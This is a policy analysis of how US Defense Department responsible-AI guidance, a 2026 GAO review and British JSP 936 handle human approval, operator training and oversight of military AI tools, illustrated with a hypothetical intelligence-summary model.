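The main item on the human decision is 2.5.3, which comes in the ideation stage, before anyone has built the system. CDAO asks, "What degree of human involvement is needed for the system once deployed?" The two sub-questions are whether there is a procedure for when the system's automated decisions or activities will require human approval, and whether the team has clearly defined the responsibilities of the system and the human, including areas of overlap.

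CDAO kept the item in the 2024 generative AI version, where it is a gate item. It also added a footnote to the US Department of Defense's memorandum on generative AI.

A team could answer the main question with "human in the loop", a common phrase meaning that a system's output has no effect until a person acts on it. The staff officer's summarizer fits that description even if the officer pastes every summary into the briefing unread.

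The sub-question on approval is more demanding. It refers to "activities", a broader term than automated decisions. A hurried team could reply that the summarizer formally makes no automated decisions, but the model selects which of the forty reports to mention and sets how certain each claim sounds. A careful team would ask whether somebody should approve those choices.

The sub-question on overlap is the most useful part of the item. "Responsibilities" must mean tasks, since under DoD's principles its personnel remain responsible for the use of AI. Both the model and the officer select what the commander needs to know. The officer may assume that the model keeps every qualification, while the vendor assumes that the officer checks for missing ones, so nobody checks whether the word "unconfirmed" was dropped. A team can prevent this by writing, "The model condenses the reports, and the officer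 confirms how certain each claim is."

Item 2.5.1 requires the scope of responsible use to be easy to understand. In the standard web version, the *RAI Toolkit*, teams must also describe the scope as they present it to users, developers and other stakeholders. The summarizer team could tell officers never to recommend moving an aircraft based on a summary alone. This would limit the damage from a bad summary even if the officer missed the error.

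### Appropriate judgment and the weapons directive

In Appendix 6 of the 2024 version, on human judgment, CDAO leaves the "appropriate" level to context. This is sensible because the crew of a ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and requiring a person to approve every shot could get the ship sunk. The commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding when to switch the defenses on and what they may fire at. Planners of a strike on a building may have days, so they could reasonably expect a person to approve each step.

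But the appendix doesn't set a minimum level for a project team to meet. The team could at least explain which features of the context led to its answer, such as the time available and the harm from a mistake. A reviewer could then object if, for example, the team assumed that the officer has two seconds to decide when the officer actually has two hours.

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Some autonomous weapons need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. Projects must also show that they have plans to stay consistent with DoD's ethical principles and the Pathway.

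CDAO suggests that projects use the toolkit to show this consistency, although the toolkit has no legal or policy authority of its own. In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna planned a version of the toolkit for these reviews, along with mock reviews to refine the paperwork. They also wanted the directive to be a "pathfinder" for adding the same requirement to other policies. If that happened, toolkit answers about human involvement could matter for systems that are not weapons. The summarizer is not a weapon, so the directive does not require a senior review of it, even if the commander acts on its output.

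The *RAI Toolkit* quotes the directive's requirement for a new senior review when a variant of an approved weapon falls outside the original approval because of substantial changes to its algorithms, missions, operational environments, target sets or expected countermeasures. The passage doesn't mention changes to the operator's job. If a unit gives each operator twice as many systems to supervise, the time for judging each target may halve while the weapon stays the same. Reviewers could treat this as a change in the operational environment, but the wording does not clearly require this.

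### Commanders and deactivation

In the 2024 version, CDAO gives mission commanders a go/no-go decision over each use of a system. This makes sense for a missile, because each launch is a separate use. For the summarizer, a "use" could be one summary, one briefing or the whole period in which the headquarters has the tool. If officers produce twenty summaries a day, the commander can't decide on each one and will in effect delegate the decision to them. The team should then record the delegation, perhaps in its answer on accountability for commanders and users. Otherwise the commander and the officers may each assume that the other is deciding when to use the tool.

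A commander or operator may also need to stop the system. Teams must establish procedures for disengaging, deactivating or rolling back a system that shows unintended behavior. In its questionnaire on responsibility flows, the US Department of Defense asks who decides to roll back a system and what types of situations would lead to a rollback, but it asks only who decides when it comes to deactivation.

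If the summarizer starts reporting ships that don't exist during a night shift, the officer on duty can stop using it, but officers at other desks will carry on unless somebody warns them or switches it off. If the only person with that authority is a program manager asleep in another time zone, the project's answer on file is correct, but the faulty tool stays in use until morning. A better answer would let the duty officer suspend the tool for the headquarters and leave the program manager to decide whether to withdraw it everywhere. Some suspensions would be mistakes, but for a summarizer a mistake means a few hours of reading by hand. Mistakenly suspending a system that protects a ship could do far more harm, so its team might want someone of higher rank to decide.

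### A complete answer for the summarizer

To answer 2.5.3 fully, the summarizer team would have to decide six things, starting with which step needs approval. The team could require approval when the officer copies a claim into the draft, when the draft goes to the commander, or when the commander moves the aircraft. Approval works best when the officer copies the claim, because the officer is still looking at the summary and can open the source report. By the time the commander decides, the recommendation no longer shows which words came from the model.

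Next, the team has to decide who approves the summary. The officer who asked for it knows the subject but has a briefing to finish, and may be reluctant to find problems. A second officer would be more independent but would take up another person's time. The headquarters might use a second officer only for briefings that recommend moving forces.

The approver also needs to see more than the summary, such as the source sentence behind each claim. DoD's question about a plan or interface for verifying individual outputs applies here, though it does not require that the approver be able to use the interface.

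Suppose, using invented figures, that the summary contains twenty claims. Checking all of them takes ninety minutes without links to the reports and forty minutes with links, or two minutes per claim. With links, an officer who has ten minutes can check five. If one claim is wrong and the officer picks five at random, the chance of checking the wrong one is 25 percent. The officer would do better to check the five claims on which the recommendation depends, and the procedure could require this whenever fewer than forty minutes are left.

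The approving officer then needs a way to disagree that still leaves the commander with a briefing. The simplest is to correct a sentence from its source. If there's no time for that, the officer could mark the unchecked claims and send the page on, or brief from the few reports they have read. Without such options, the officer must either approve the page or arrive without a briefing, and most people would approve it.

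CDAO covers some forms of disagreement in the deployment stage, where it asks whether there is a portal or system for flagging concerns and what protections exist for whistleblowers. These matter when an officer notices the same fault every week and superiors would rather not hear about it. They are much less useful when the officer needs to change a page ten minutes before a briefing and can't wait for someone to read a report.

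Finally, the team must decide whether to record disagreement. A log that records only approvals is hard to interpret. If testers found that 2 in every 100 summaries contain an error, about eight in 400 should. The chance that none does is 0.98^400, or about 3 in 10,000, provided the errors are independent and the rate still holds. So if the log shows 400 approvals and no corrections or refusals, either officers are missing errors or they are fixing them without recording the fixes. A reviewer can find out which by checking a sample of the approved pages.

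The *RAI Toolkit* has an item that could help with the record. Teams describe how they plan to add near misses to an incident repository so that other projects can learn from them. An officer who restores "unconfirmed" just before the briefing has caught a near miss, but the team will learn of it only if the correction leaves a record or the officer reports it.

The table compares the six matters with the items on human involvement, responsibility, reporting and use.

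| Matter | Do the items cover it? | Closest question or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Which step needs approval | Yes | Procedure for human approval (2.5.3) |
| Who approves | Partly | Accountability flows for commanders and users |
| What the approver sees | Partly | Plan or interface for verifying individual outputs |
| How long the approver has | No | Expected conditions of use |
| How the approver disagrees | Partly | Channel for flagging concerns |
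| Whether anyone records disagreement | Partly | Near misses in the incident repository |

A team could also raise the shortage of time in DAGR or in the toolkit's appendix of further questions on impact, but both are ways of analyzing a risk. Giving the ten-minute deadline a high score in DAGR would record the problem accurately but wouldn't give the officer more time.

### Approval without the means to refuse

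A project team can therefore fully document an approval step even if the person approving has no practical way to refuse. Its answer to 2.5.3 might read: "An intelligence officer approves every summary before it goes to the commander." That answer describes a procedure and a clear division of tasks. But at the headquarters, the officer might approve a summary because the reports it summarizes are on a network that can't be opened from that desk, the briefing starts in ten minutes, and the commander complained the last time a page was late.

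The paperwork may make the officer's position worse. CDAO points out that toolkit records allow a project under scrutiny to quickly demonstrate its "due diligence in identifying and mitigating risk", which is a fair benefit for a team that did the work. But if the aircraft goes to the wrong port, the same records will show a sound procedure and an officer who approved a false claim. An investigator who reads only those records will probably blame the officer, even though the people who designed the step had more power to prevent the error.

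This kind of approval can also harm the approver. Under item 2.4.3 of the 2024 version, teams plan to measure burdens that include moral injury, the lasting distress of people who have done, or failed to prevent, something that violates their own moral beliefs. An officer who approved a false report without time to read it, and later learned that people died because of it, could plausibly suffer this injury. To reduce that burden, the team would have to examine how the approval works as well as how often the model is wrong.

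CDAO's standard assessment on the web no longer mentions moral injuries. An earlier web version had the heading "Design to Reduce Ethical/Risk Burdens", while the later *RAI Toolkit* has "Design to Reduce Risk" and mentions only cognitive load, dilemmas and other "risk burdens". A team can still count moral injury among these other burdens, but it is less likely to think of it, especially on a project that seems to be about paperwork.

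The burdens that remain in the item are hard to measure, because a bad system can reduce them too. Johnson and Hanna want responsible AI to spare operators "difficult ethical situations and choices". The summary that drops "unconfirmed" does so by hiding from officers that they need to decide how much weight to give a doubtful source. They also finish sooner than officers who read the original report. If the team surveyed both groups about their workload and dilemmas, the faulty summary would look like an improvement. The team should therefore also check whether officers still notice the decisions that are theirs to make.

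### What only the command can decide

CDAO could reply that a project team doesn't control whether officers have the time and authority to refuse, any more than it controls their training. The headquarters sets the time of the briefing, and the commander decides whether a late page is acceptable, so a vendor can't guarantee every officer forty minutes.

This is true of the time available, but the time needed depends largely on the design. In the example above, links cut a full check from ninety minutes to forty. The team can measure how long a check takes by watching officers work, and it only needs the command to say how long officers usually have. If they have two hours, the approval step is realistic. If they have ten minutes, the team can redesign the step or tell the command that officers will be able to check only a quarter of each page.

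Several items come close to requiring this conversation. In item 2.1.1, teams frame the requirements in operational terms and include a "complete set of situations and conditions expected". A ten-minute deadline is a condition, so a thorough team would ask about it. In item 2.5.4, teams establish who is responsible for what and consider how this changes between stages. They could hardly do this well for the use stage without consulting the people who will be in charge then. The answer to the question about accountability for commanders and users also depends on the command, although a team could answer it by drawing its own chart.

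None of these items requires the team to get a commitment from the command about the approving officer's time or authority to refuse. A team can list the deadline among the expected conditions without asking whether the command would ever extend it, and can name the officer as accountable without finding out whether anyone would support a refusal.

DoD is more thorough about the person who certifies changes to the system during development. In the questionnaire, the team must say whether this person has the "requisite authority" to assess changes and order corrections, and whether they have full visibility of the system's inputs, outputs and evaluation metrics. The team must also say whether procedures exist to maintain continuity if someone else takes over the role. DoD evidently recognizes that naming someone to certify something is not enough if that person lacks power and information.

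The officer who approves a summary needs much the same. CDAO could adapt those questions to ask whether the approver has the authority to refuse an output, can see the material it is based on and has enough time to check it, and who at the receiving command has confirmed this. The team would need an answer from the command, which could come with its reply about training, but the team would not need any control over the briefing schedule.

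The time available could change after such a reply. A new commander might want briefings twice as often, and in a crisis nobody will wait forty minutes for a page about a port. The team should therefore ask the command to report any lasting change, and should plan what officers will do when time is too short. In a crisis, they could send the page on with its unchecked claims marked. The commander may still move the aircraft, but will know that nobody has confirmed the loading.

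## Which questions can be skipped, and what projects have done with them

The toolkit is voluntary, so a project team doesn't have to ask the command for any commitment, and a team that uses it may pick the items that suit its project. In the guide to the web version, however, CDAO urges even small teams to "thoroughly delve into all the steps and roles". CDAO also offers a shorter route for teams in a hurry by labeling certain questions "GATE".

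### Gate items

In the 2024 generative AI version, gate items are those CDAO recommends for every use case. A team can skip them as freely as any other item, even though the word "gate" suggests that the team must give a good answer before it can proceed. A program manager or a contract could make them compulsory for a particular project.

By one count, 31 of the 115 numbered items in the 2024 version (27 percent) are gate items. The count is only a rough guide to the work involved, because item 2.5.3, on human involvement, contains three questions, while some other items are single instructions.

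One way to sort the items is by what a complete answer must describe. An item concerns data and the model if the team could answer it fully by describing the training data or the model's test results. It concerns security if the answer must describe attackers and defenses, and the organization if the answer must describe who is in charge or who pays. An item concerns the operator only if a complete answer must describe what the people who use the system know, do or decide.

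By this rule, at least two gate items, human involvement and the audit of operational users, concern the operator. A third, the budget list, mainly concerns the organization but includes user training. All four items under "Train Users" concern the operator, but none is a gate item.

| Item in the 2024 version | Mainly concerns | Gate item? |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of human involvement (2.5.3) | Operator | Yes |
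| Budget list that includes user training | Organization | Yes |
| Audit or oversight of operational users | Operator | Yes |
| How the team will judge whether training succeeded (6.2.4) | Operator | No |
| The other three items under "Train Users" | Operator | No |

Suppose the team buying the staff officer's summarizer answers only the gate items. It states that an officer approves every summary, sets aside money for a course and plans an audit of how officers use the tool. It doesn't have to say what the course covers or find out whether anyone learned from it. If the audit shows that officers open the source reports for only one claim in twenty, the team won't know whether they never learned to check, and so need a better course, or learned but stopped doing it, in which case they may need a later deadline.

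The missing tags are weak evidence that CDAO considers training unimportant. If 31 tags were assigned at random among 115 items, the chance that all four training items would go untagged is (84 × 83 × 82 × 81) / (115 × 114 × 113 × 112), or about 28 percent. CDAO did not choose at random, and it may have had a good reason to leave the training items untagged. A team that forgets the budget before signing a contract may be unable to fix the mistake later, whereas the receiving command can still improve a course after the system arrives. But this reason doesn't explain why the audit is a gate item, because a team could add an audit later too.

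Leaving out the training items doesn't save much time either. If a team spent 15 minutes on each item (an invented figure), all 115 would take almost 29 hours and the 31 gate items would take 7 hours and 45 minutes. Adding the four training items to the gate items would take one more hour. Testing officers properly would take far longer, but just having to explain how it would judge the training could show a team that it had no plan.

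### The rapid deployment version

By 2025 the toolkit had an even shorter version. A slide by Johnson, then DoD's chief of responsible AI, shows the web application with a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" that "displays most essential assessment questions". Johnson doesn't list the questions or explain how CDAO chose them.

The "most essential" questions may be the gate items, in which case a team using the rapid version would see the question about human involvement but none of the training items. If CDAO made a new selection instead, it could have added the training items or dropped the audit. For operators, which questions are on the list matters more than how many there are, because a team that sees only the "most essential" ones will reasonably assume it can skip the rest.

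There is still a good case for a short version. Johnson lists gaps in the workforce for AI assurance (showing that a system does what it should) and the pace of the technology among the conditions DoD has to cope with. A team without specialists might answer thirty questions properly but abandon a list of 115 halfway through. To deal with these conditions, Johnson proposes crowdsourcing, automating and drawing on several disciplines. Automation could help fill in the model's test results, but software can't report how officers behave unless somebody has watched them or recorded what they do.

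### Eleven vendors in 2022

A team can also effectively skip a question by answering it too briefly. In 2022, 11 technology vendors with active prototypes tried the Defense Innovation Unit's (DIU) worksheets. DIU reports that in a number of cases, the vendors' first answers were too short to meaningfully assess whether the program complied.

The remedy was to tell vendors how much work to expect, and ideally to show them examples. DIU roughly estimates 2 to 6 hours per worksheet, or 6 to 18 hours for all three, though the time varies widely with the project's risk. It says that some questions, such as those on harms modeling and plans for handling errors, may need long answers, while a question about metrics should need only a short one.

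That last piece of advice is sensible for a metric such as the share of summaries faithful to the reports, though it may be poor for one that includes people. "Errors that reach the commander" is short enough, but a reviewer would also need to know which officers took part, how long they had and whether they could open the sources.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) could improve weak answers because it had people who could recognize them. Each project had a program manager and a technical expert from DIU, supported by a dedicated team of technical and ethical specialists. DIU calls this demand on staff "considerable", although it had tried to keep the guidelines light, and says the experts were integral to the guidelines' success. Vendors with a contractual duty to comply also usually needed DIU to accept their completed worksheets, so DIU could ask for more if a vendor wrote only "Users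 will receive training". A team that fills in CDAO's toolkit voluntarily may have nobody to reject a weak answer.

Vendors had practical reasons for being brief. One did not want to explain how it checked for unintended bias, because that might reveal commercially sensitive details of its algorithm. DIU resolved the concern by promising confidentiality and asking for a description of the metrics instead of the source code. Other companies were unsure whether the guidelines were law and spent time consulting their lawyers. DIU recommended including the work in the contract's statement of work from the start, so that vendors could plan and price it.

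The same advice would suit operator testing. If DoD asks for a test with forty officers after the vendor has set its price, the vendor has a reason to offer an afternoon test with five employees instead. Including the test in the original request lets each bidder account for its cost and lets DoD compare their plans.

DIU suggests treating a company's grasp of responsible AI as a sign of general competence, because vendors who understood the requirements well also tended to perform well overall. This suggestion rests on 11 vendors and no published scores, so it is more an impression than a measurement. It probably doesn't show that answering the questions improves a product, since a capable company is likely to give good answers and build a good product. Once vendors know that good answers help win contracts, some will hire people to write them, which would make the answers a weaker sign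 of competence.

### Monitoring without money

The review's least encouraging findings concern what happens after deployment. The Defense Innovation Unit reports that in many cases DoD lacked the people or tools to monitor vendors' performance and relied on the vendors to monitor themselves. DoD customers rarely budgeted for monitoring models after deployment. Most vendors that had reached deployment were slow or reluctant to share how they managed their models unless the government specifically required it.

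A vendor can check its own summarizer for dropped qualifications, although it has an interest in finding few of them. It is much less able to check how the officers use the summaries. If they work on a classified network, the vendor may never see which summaries they corrected or how often they opened a source. Money for monitoring the model would not solve this, because someone at the headquarters has to collect the information.

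Vendors also gave low priority to tools for observing and explaining their models, because the tools were hard to build into existing systems or the vendors lacked the staff. An officer who wants to see where a claim came from may therefore be asking for the kind of feature that vendors tend to postpone.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) groups its recommendations into legal, procurement, technical and operational ones. The operational recommendations cover specialist staff for reviews, a quick risk assessment to decide how much review each project needs, and better integration with vendors' engineering. No recommendation in any of the four groups addresses operators' competence, their reliance on a system's output or their power to refuse it. The only training DIU recommends is for DoD personnel who audit AI systems. As far as DIU knew, nobody in the defense enterprise had yet audited a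 deployed AI system.

This gap does not prove that the projects had no trouble with operators. DIU was reviewing how well its worksheets worked for the people filling them in, and the systems were prototypes. But DIU could also have used the review to report whether the planning question about end users had changed any design, and it did not.

Its idea of a quick risk assessment could help because the gate items are the same for every project, so they can't direct effort to the systems where operators' mistakes would do the most harm. A short set of screening questions could cover whether a person acts on the output, how soon, and what happens if the output is wrong. The answers would show which projects need to test their users before fielding.

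### What congressional auditors found in 2026

Four years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, carried out a broader review of how DoD was following its guidance on responsible AI. A Senate committee report had called for the review, and GAO published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on October 14, 2026. GAO surveyed 10 DoD components, such as military services and defense agencies, and asked each about one selected use of AI. These uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

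The main figures below come from Military Times and an NPR story on KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Respondents whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Respondents who said requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Respondents who didn't know whether there would be continuous monitoring after deployment | 3 of 10 |
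| Components that said sharing resources and best practices would help | 6 of 10 |
| Pathway tasks incomplete in April 2026 | 29 of 64 |
| Posts filled in CDAO's Responsible AI Division in February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

The six respondents who reported risks may be better off than the four who didn't, because the toolkit is largely meant to make teams find risks, and a system for recognizing targets certainly has some. The other four may have been at an early stage, or may not have looked for risks.

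The finding on requirements is unclear because news reports describe it differently. KJZZ reports that requirements for four of the projects weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which could mean that only some requirements fell short. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements matched the tenets. Either way, the effect on operators could be serious, because a vendor builds and tests what the requirements call for. If the summarizer's requirements do not mention officers, the vendor has met its obligations once the software works.

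But most respondents had taken at least initial steps toward the tenets, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that some projects were at an early stage. She said of the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". DoD had signaled that components should follow them but had not issued them as a department instruction, and using the toolkit to carry them out is voluntary.

### Too few people to ask

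In April 2026, almost four years after the Pathway was released, 29 of its 64 tasks (45 percent) were still incomplete. That count gives every task equal weight. According to GAO, one of the first tasks DoD completed was for components to hire or designate people to lead on responsible AI, which a component can do by giving someone a second title. Building a training program for operators takes much longer but would also count as one task.

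DoD reported 378 AI use cases in February 2026, when the Responsible AI Division had three people. That is 126 use cases per person, compared with about 38 if all ten posts had been filled. The division was never meant to review every project, because the Pathway leaves implementation to the components. Still, respondents told GAO that more access to people who knew the guidance would help them follow it, and DIU's experience with thin answers suggests they were right. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while CDAO was restructuring.

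Components also had no forum for discussing responsible AI with each other while CDAO's Responsible AI Working Council was not meeting, from late 2024 until August 2025, Military Times reports. CDAO published the generative AI toolkit in December 2024, so for most of its first eight months, teams using it had no council meetings where they could ask what an item meant or how others had answered it. CDAO officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components said they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. One kind of problem is that people interpret the guidance differently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

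Components will probably interpret the operator items differently, because many of the items leave the important terms undefined. One component may count training as successful when officers finish the course, and another only when they find planted errors. Through a working council, the first could learn of the second's test and adopt it. GAO recommended a charter that sets out the council's duties and how often it meets, and asked CDAO to deal with its staffing needs. DoD agreed to both, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by October 22.

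GAO also suggested that Congress order DoD to act on older recommendations. One comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which found that DoD could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that require AI skills. Whether an operator's position counts depends on how DoD defines that workforce. For example, a staff officer who checks machine-written summaries every day has an intelligence job, but it now requires an AI skill that the job description may not mention.

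### What a survey of officials can show

Neither NPR nor Military Times reports a finding on operator training, although GAO may well have asked about it. One of the survey's six tenets, warfighter trust, calls for training, so an official who said a project was aligned with all six was implying that the project had addressed training. That answer would not show what the operators could do.

The comments on operators in Military Times come from an outside expert, Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He warns that the staff shortage could slow the spread of AI literacy through the force. In his view, service members must understand a system's limits and recognize when they should not leave a decision to it, and appropriate human judgment depends on development, testing and training together. His argument fits the experiments on automation bias, but GAO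 did not measure this.

Ten use cases are also too few to support an estimate for all 378. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 74 percent. GAO did not draw them at random, so even that wide range may not hold for the rest. The survey does show that the problem exists in several projects, including some that a component was willing to discuss with auditors.

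Some of the answers are more believable than others. An official has little reason to tell Congress's auditors that a project falls short if it doesn't, so the four admissions are fairly strong evidence, unless the officials misunderstood the tenets. An official who reports "initial steps" has more to gain, and the phrase could describe anything from a tested course to a meeting about one. "Don't know" is harder to classify. The official may be the wrong person to ask, and the project may have an excellent monitoring plan. But if someone involved in building a system doesn't know whether anyone will monitor it after fielding, the operators probably don't know whom to tell when it starts to fail.

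To learn about the operators themselves, auditors would have to visit them at work. They could choose five of the ten systems, ask to see the results of any training tests, and watch a few people use each system for a morning. They could also ask both a project manager and an operator what happens if the output looks wrong ten minutes before a briefing. If their answers differ, the operator's is the better guide to what will happen.

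### The 2026 strategy

GAO did its review while DoD was changing its priorities. In August 2025 the department moved CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, so it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts feared this would sideline DoD's work on AI. Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy chief, disagreed, saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had let the office "move much more quickly".

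In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force and set new timelines for development. According to GAO's summary, the strategy keeps the term "responsible AI" but expands its meaning to include using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and treating objectivity as a primary criterion for buying a model.

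Both additions concern the model and the terms on which DoD buys it, not the competence of the person using it, but they could still affect that person. Suppose a vendor's terms required a human to confirm each claim in an intelligence summary before anyone acted on it. DoD might regard this requirement as a limit on lawful use and buy a model whose terms omit it. The officer could still confirm each claim, but the duty to do so would have to come from DoD's own rules or from the headquarters.

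The strategy also directs the department to use metrics that assess how new AI capabilities affect the mission, and this could help operators. If the summarizer team measured how many false reports reach the commander, it would have to include officers in the test, even if it had never opened the toolkit. But it could instead choose a metric such as pages produced per day, which would rise if officers stopped checking.

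DoD does not seem to have withdrawn the toolkit. CDAO still had the launch notice for the generative AI version on its website in July 2026, and the page that lists end users among the toolkit's participants uses the department's new name. But an online notice is weak evidence that anyone is still updating the questions or helping teams answer them. CDAO also claims on its overview page that DoD develops and deploys AI only when it is aligned with the ethical principles. GAO asked about the tenets, so its findings do not directly contradict this claim, but they make it harder to accept without evidence from individual projects.

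### Speed first, or speed through care

In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth argued for accepting some risk. He called staffing and committee cycles of months and years unacceptable, and said the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This is a serious argument for an armed service. If an adversary's staff can process forty reports in ten minutes, an officer who spends two hours on them may give the commander accurate advice too late. Incident reports will not record the harm from that delay.

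GAO says DoD must be responsible as it speeds up, so that warfighters can "quickly and confidently adopt" AI. It takes this reasoning from DoD's Pathway, which presents responsible AI as a way to speed adoption by overcoming hesitancy. Johnson's slides make the same case.

The growth of GenAI.mil is some evidence against this view. Commercial AI tools spread through much of DoD in about six months, before many of the people using them could have had much training, so hesitancy evidently did not hold them back. GAO could answer that opening an account is a minimal form of adoption. Trying a chatbot for a letter does not show that a Marine would rely on a targeting system, where a mistake could kill someone and hesitancy may be much stronger.

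The two sides are also talking about different delays. Hegseth objects to committees, and operators gain nothing when a project waits four months for a signature. DIU's worksheets take hours, although reviewing them takes skilled staff. A planted-error test takes more of officers' time, but it could delay the project by just a week or two. DoD could eliminate the four-month committee wait and still run the test.

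A team might not have to wait for the test. It could give the summarizer to ten officers right away, with a second reader for every page, and plant errors in some of the practice summaries while the officers work. If the officers catch enough of the errors, the team drops the second reader and gives the tool to everyone. This takes more staff than immediate fielding, and it would not suit a weapon, because even the first mistake could do serious harm.

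DoD could find out whether careful preparation speeds adoption. It could introduce the summarizer at twenty similar headquarters, choose ten at random for the training and the planted-error test, and give the others only the vendor's manual. After six months, it would compare how many officers used the tool for real briefings, how soon they started, and how many false claims reached their commanders. If the trained headquarters were slower to start and no more accurate, Hegseth would have a good reason to drop the test for tools of this kind.

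## How British, Australian and NATO guidance treats the operator

Britain also wants to adopt AI quickly, but its defense ministry has made much of its guidance compulsory. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP (Joint Service Publication) 936, applies to all defense projects that include AI. Version 1.1 of Part 1, the directive, dates from November 2024. In April 2026, the policy tracker AGORA still listed that version as the enacted text in its entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one is due by November 2026.

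### What is compulsory in Britain

JSP 936, a UK Ministry of Defence publication, requires all ministry staff to apply it throughout a system's life. The ministry says this especially applies to end users, among others, and defines them broadly enough to include operators, maintainers and trainers of any rank. The publication uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff are to follow as far as possible. American operators have no comparable duty under a voluntary toolkit.

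However, "must" is less strict here than it sounds. The cover note calls the publication an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. A project that can't meet a requirement may tailor it but must then assess and manage the additional risk, whereas an American team can skip a toolkit item without having to assess the risk.

The staff officer's summarizer would probably be covered, since tools that support decisions are in scope. Common office tools are out of scope if the material they produce carries little risk, though users remain responsible for checking the output. A general chatbot could therefore be out of scope when an officer uses it to draft a leave request, but in scope when the same officer uses it to summarize forty port reports for a commander. This is sensible for a tool with no fixed task, but it requires someone, usually the officer,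 to notice when the risk changes.

### Competence and reliance

The strongest British provision on competence requires all staff to have appropriate training and supervision "until sufficient competence is acquired". Supervision is useful because a new officer could start using an AI summarizer while an experienced colleague checks each page. The rule resembles a standard, since an officer can fall short of it. But the UK Ministry of Defence doesn't define "sufficient" and acknowledges that it has no set competency profiles for AI roles, so a commander could decide that an hour's briefing is enough.

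The rules on design are more precise. Projects must involve users in developing and testing a system, including after software updates and retraining. They must also include human factors requirements, with "associated acceptance criteria", in the project's documents. For example, the summarizer team could require that officers given two hours correct three of every four planted errors. The system could fail that standard, and because people who know the job would choose it, it would avoid the problem of a single pass mark for all of defense. But the team could also satisfy the rule with a criterion about on-screen text size.

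The ministry wants training to help users "calibrate their trust in the system" under different conditions. This is a better aim than CDAO's because calibration can also mean trusting a system less, whereas CDAO mostly wants to find out whether trust can rise. The ministry also considers it essential that training include unusual cases that force people to fall back on other ways of working. For the staff officer, that could mean a morning without the summarizer, which would also help preserve the skill of reading reports unaided.

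However, none of this is worded as a "must". Those who analyze training needs "should" consider calibration, and the ministry calls training "critical" and "essential", words that its rule on mandatory and advisory wording doesn't cover. *Principles into Practice*, a discussion card made with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, gives a generous reading of the training paragraphs when it describes JSP 936 as mandating qualified personnel and so ensuring that they understand how systems behave.

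Under one compulsory rule, the level of confidence that a project develops in a system "must be commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", and the people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate. Suppose tests show that 98 of every 100 summaries are faithful to the reports. That may be enough evidence if officers check every claim, but too little if they paste the summaries into the briefing unread. The same results could become inadequate after three months if officers have stopped opening the sources.

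The American questions about confidence don't connect the two as this rule does. To apply the rule properly, a risk owner would have to find out how much officers actually rely on the tool. But they could instead use the level of reliance described in the design documents, where every officer checks every claim.

### The decision and the handover

For each agreed context of use, a British project must state where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. If the context changes, the project must re-examine how people exercise control. The UK Ministry of Defence includes human involvement in its description of context, so this requirement arguably applies when a unit doubles the number of systems each operator supervises. The American directive on autonomous weapons doesn't clearly require a new review in that case.

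The ministry also states that a system's behavior is "not solely the responsibility of the operator". An officer who approved a false report with ten minutes to spare could cite this if investigators asked who was at fault. Another rule requires a label on documents made with the help of AI, so the commander would at least know that a model contributed to the recommendation, but not which words it wrote.

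The British text goes further than the American one on handing over a system. Each major organization in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system passes from development to operational use, the current senior officer must ensure that the receiving organization has proper arrangements for accountability. The new senior officer "must understand and accept the risk" of using the system.

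No American item requires a comparable acceptance from the receiving command. If British testers find that officers miss most errors, the receiving organization's senior officer has to accept that risk personally, and so has a good reason to ask for a better course or a second reader first. But the senior officer may be far from the headquarters and could accept the risk without telling the people who write the course. If the same organization develops and uses the system, one person may both hand it over and accept the risk.

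British guidance says that a subject matter expert "should" make additional checks on AI output when it supports important or risky decisions. This is more specific than CDAO's question about human approval because it states who should check and when. But it is only a recommendation, and it doesn't cover whether the expert has enough time, can open the sources or may hold the output back.

The recommendation could fail for lack of time alone. In the earlier example, a summary had twenty claims, one of them wrong, and an officer with ten minutes could check five. If an expert also has ten minutes and each picks five claims at random, the chance that at least one of them checks the wrong claim is 1 − 0.75², or about 44 percent. If they divide the list between them, it is 50 percent. The false claim still reaches the commander about half the time, even though the headquarters has followed the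 recommendation and doubled the staff time.

### What Britain has done with it

In May 2024, before the current version of the directive, the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency briefed the ministry's ethics panel on putting the directive into practice, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The minutes include a warning that responsible AI "is not free" and that budgets need to allow for training and skills.

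The UK Ministry of Defence has since reported on its progress in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Each of its major organizations has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The appointments are evidence that the ministry has followed its own governance rule, but they don't show whether any staff officers have learned to check an AI-generated summary.

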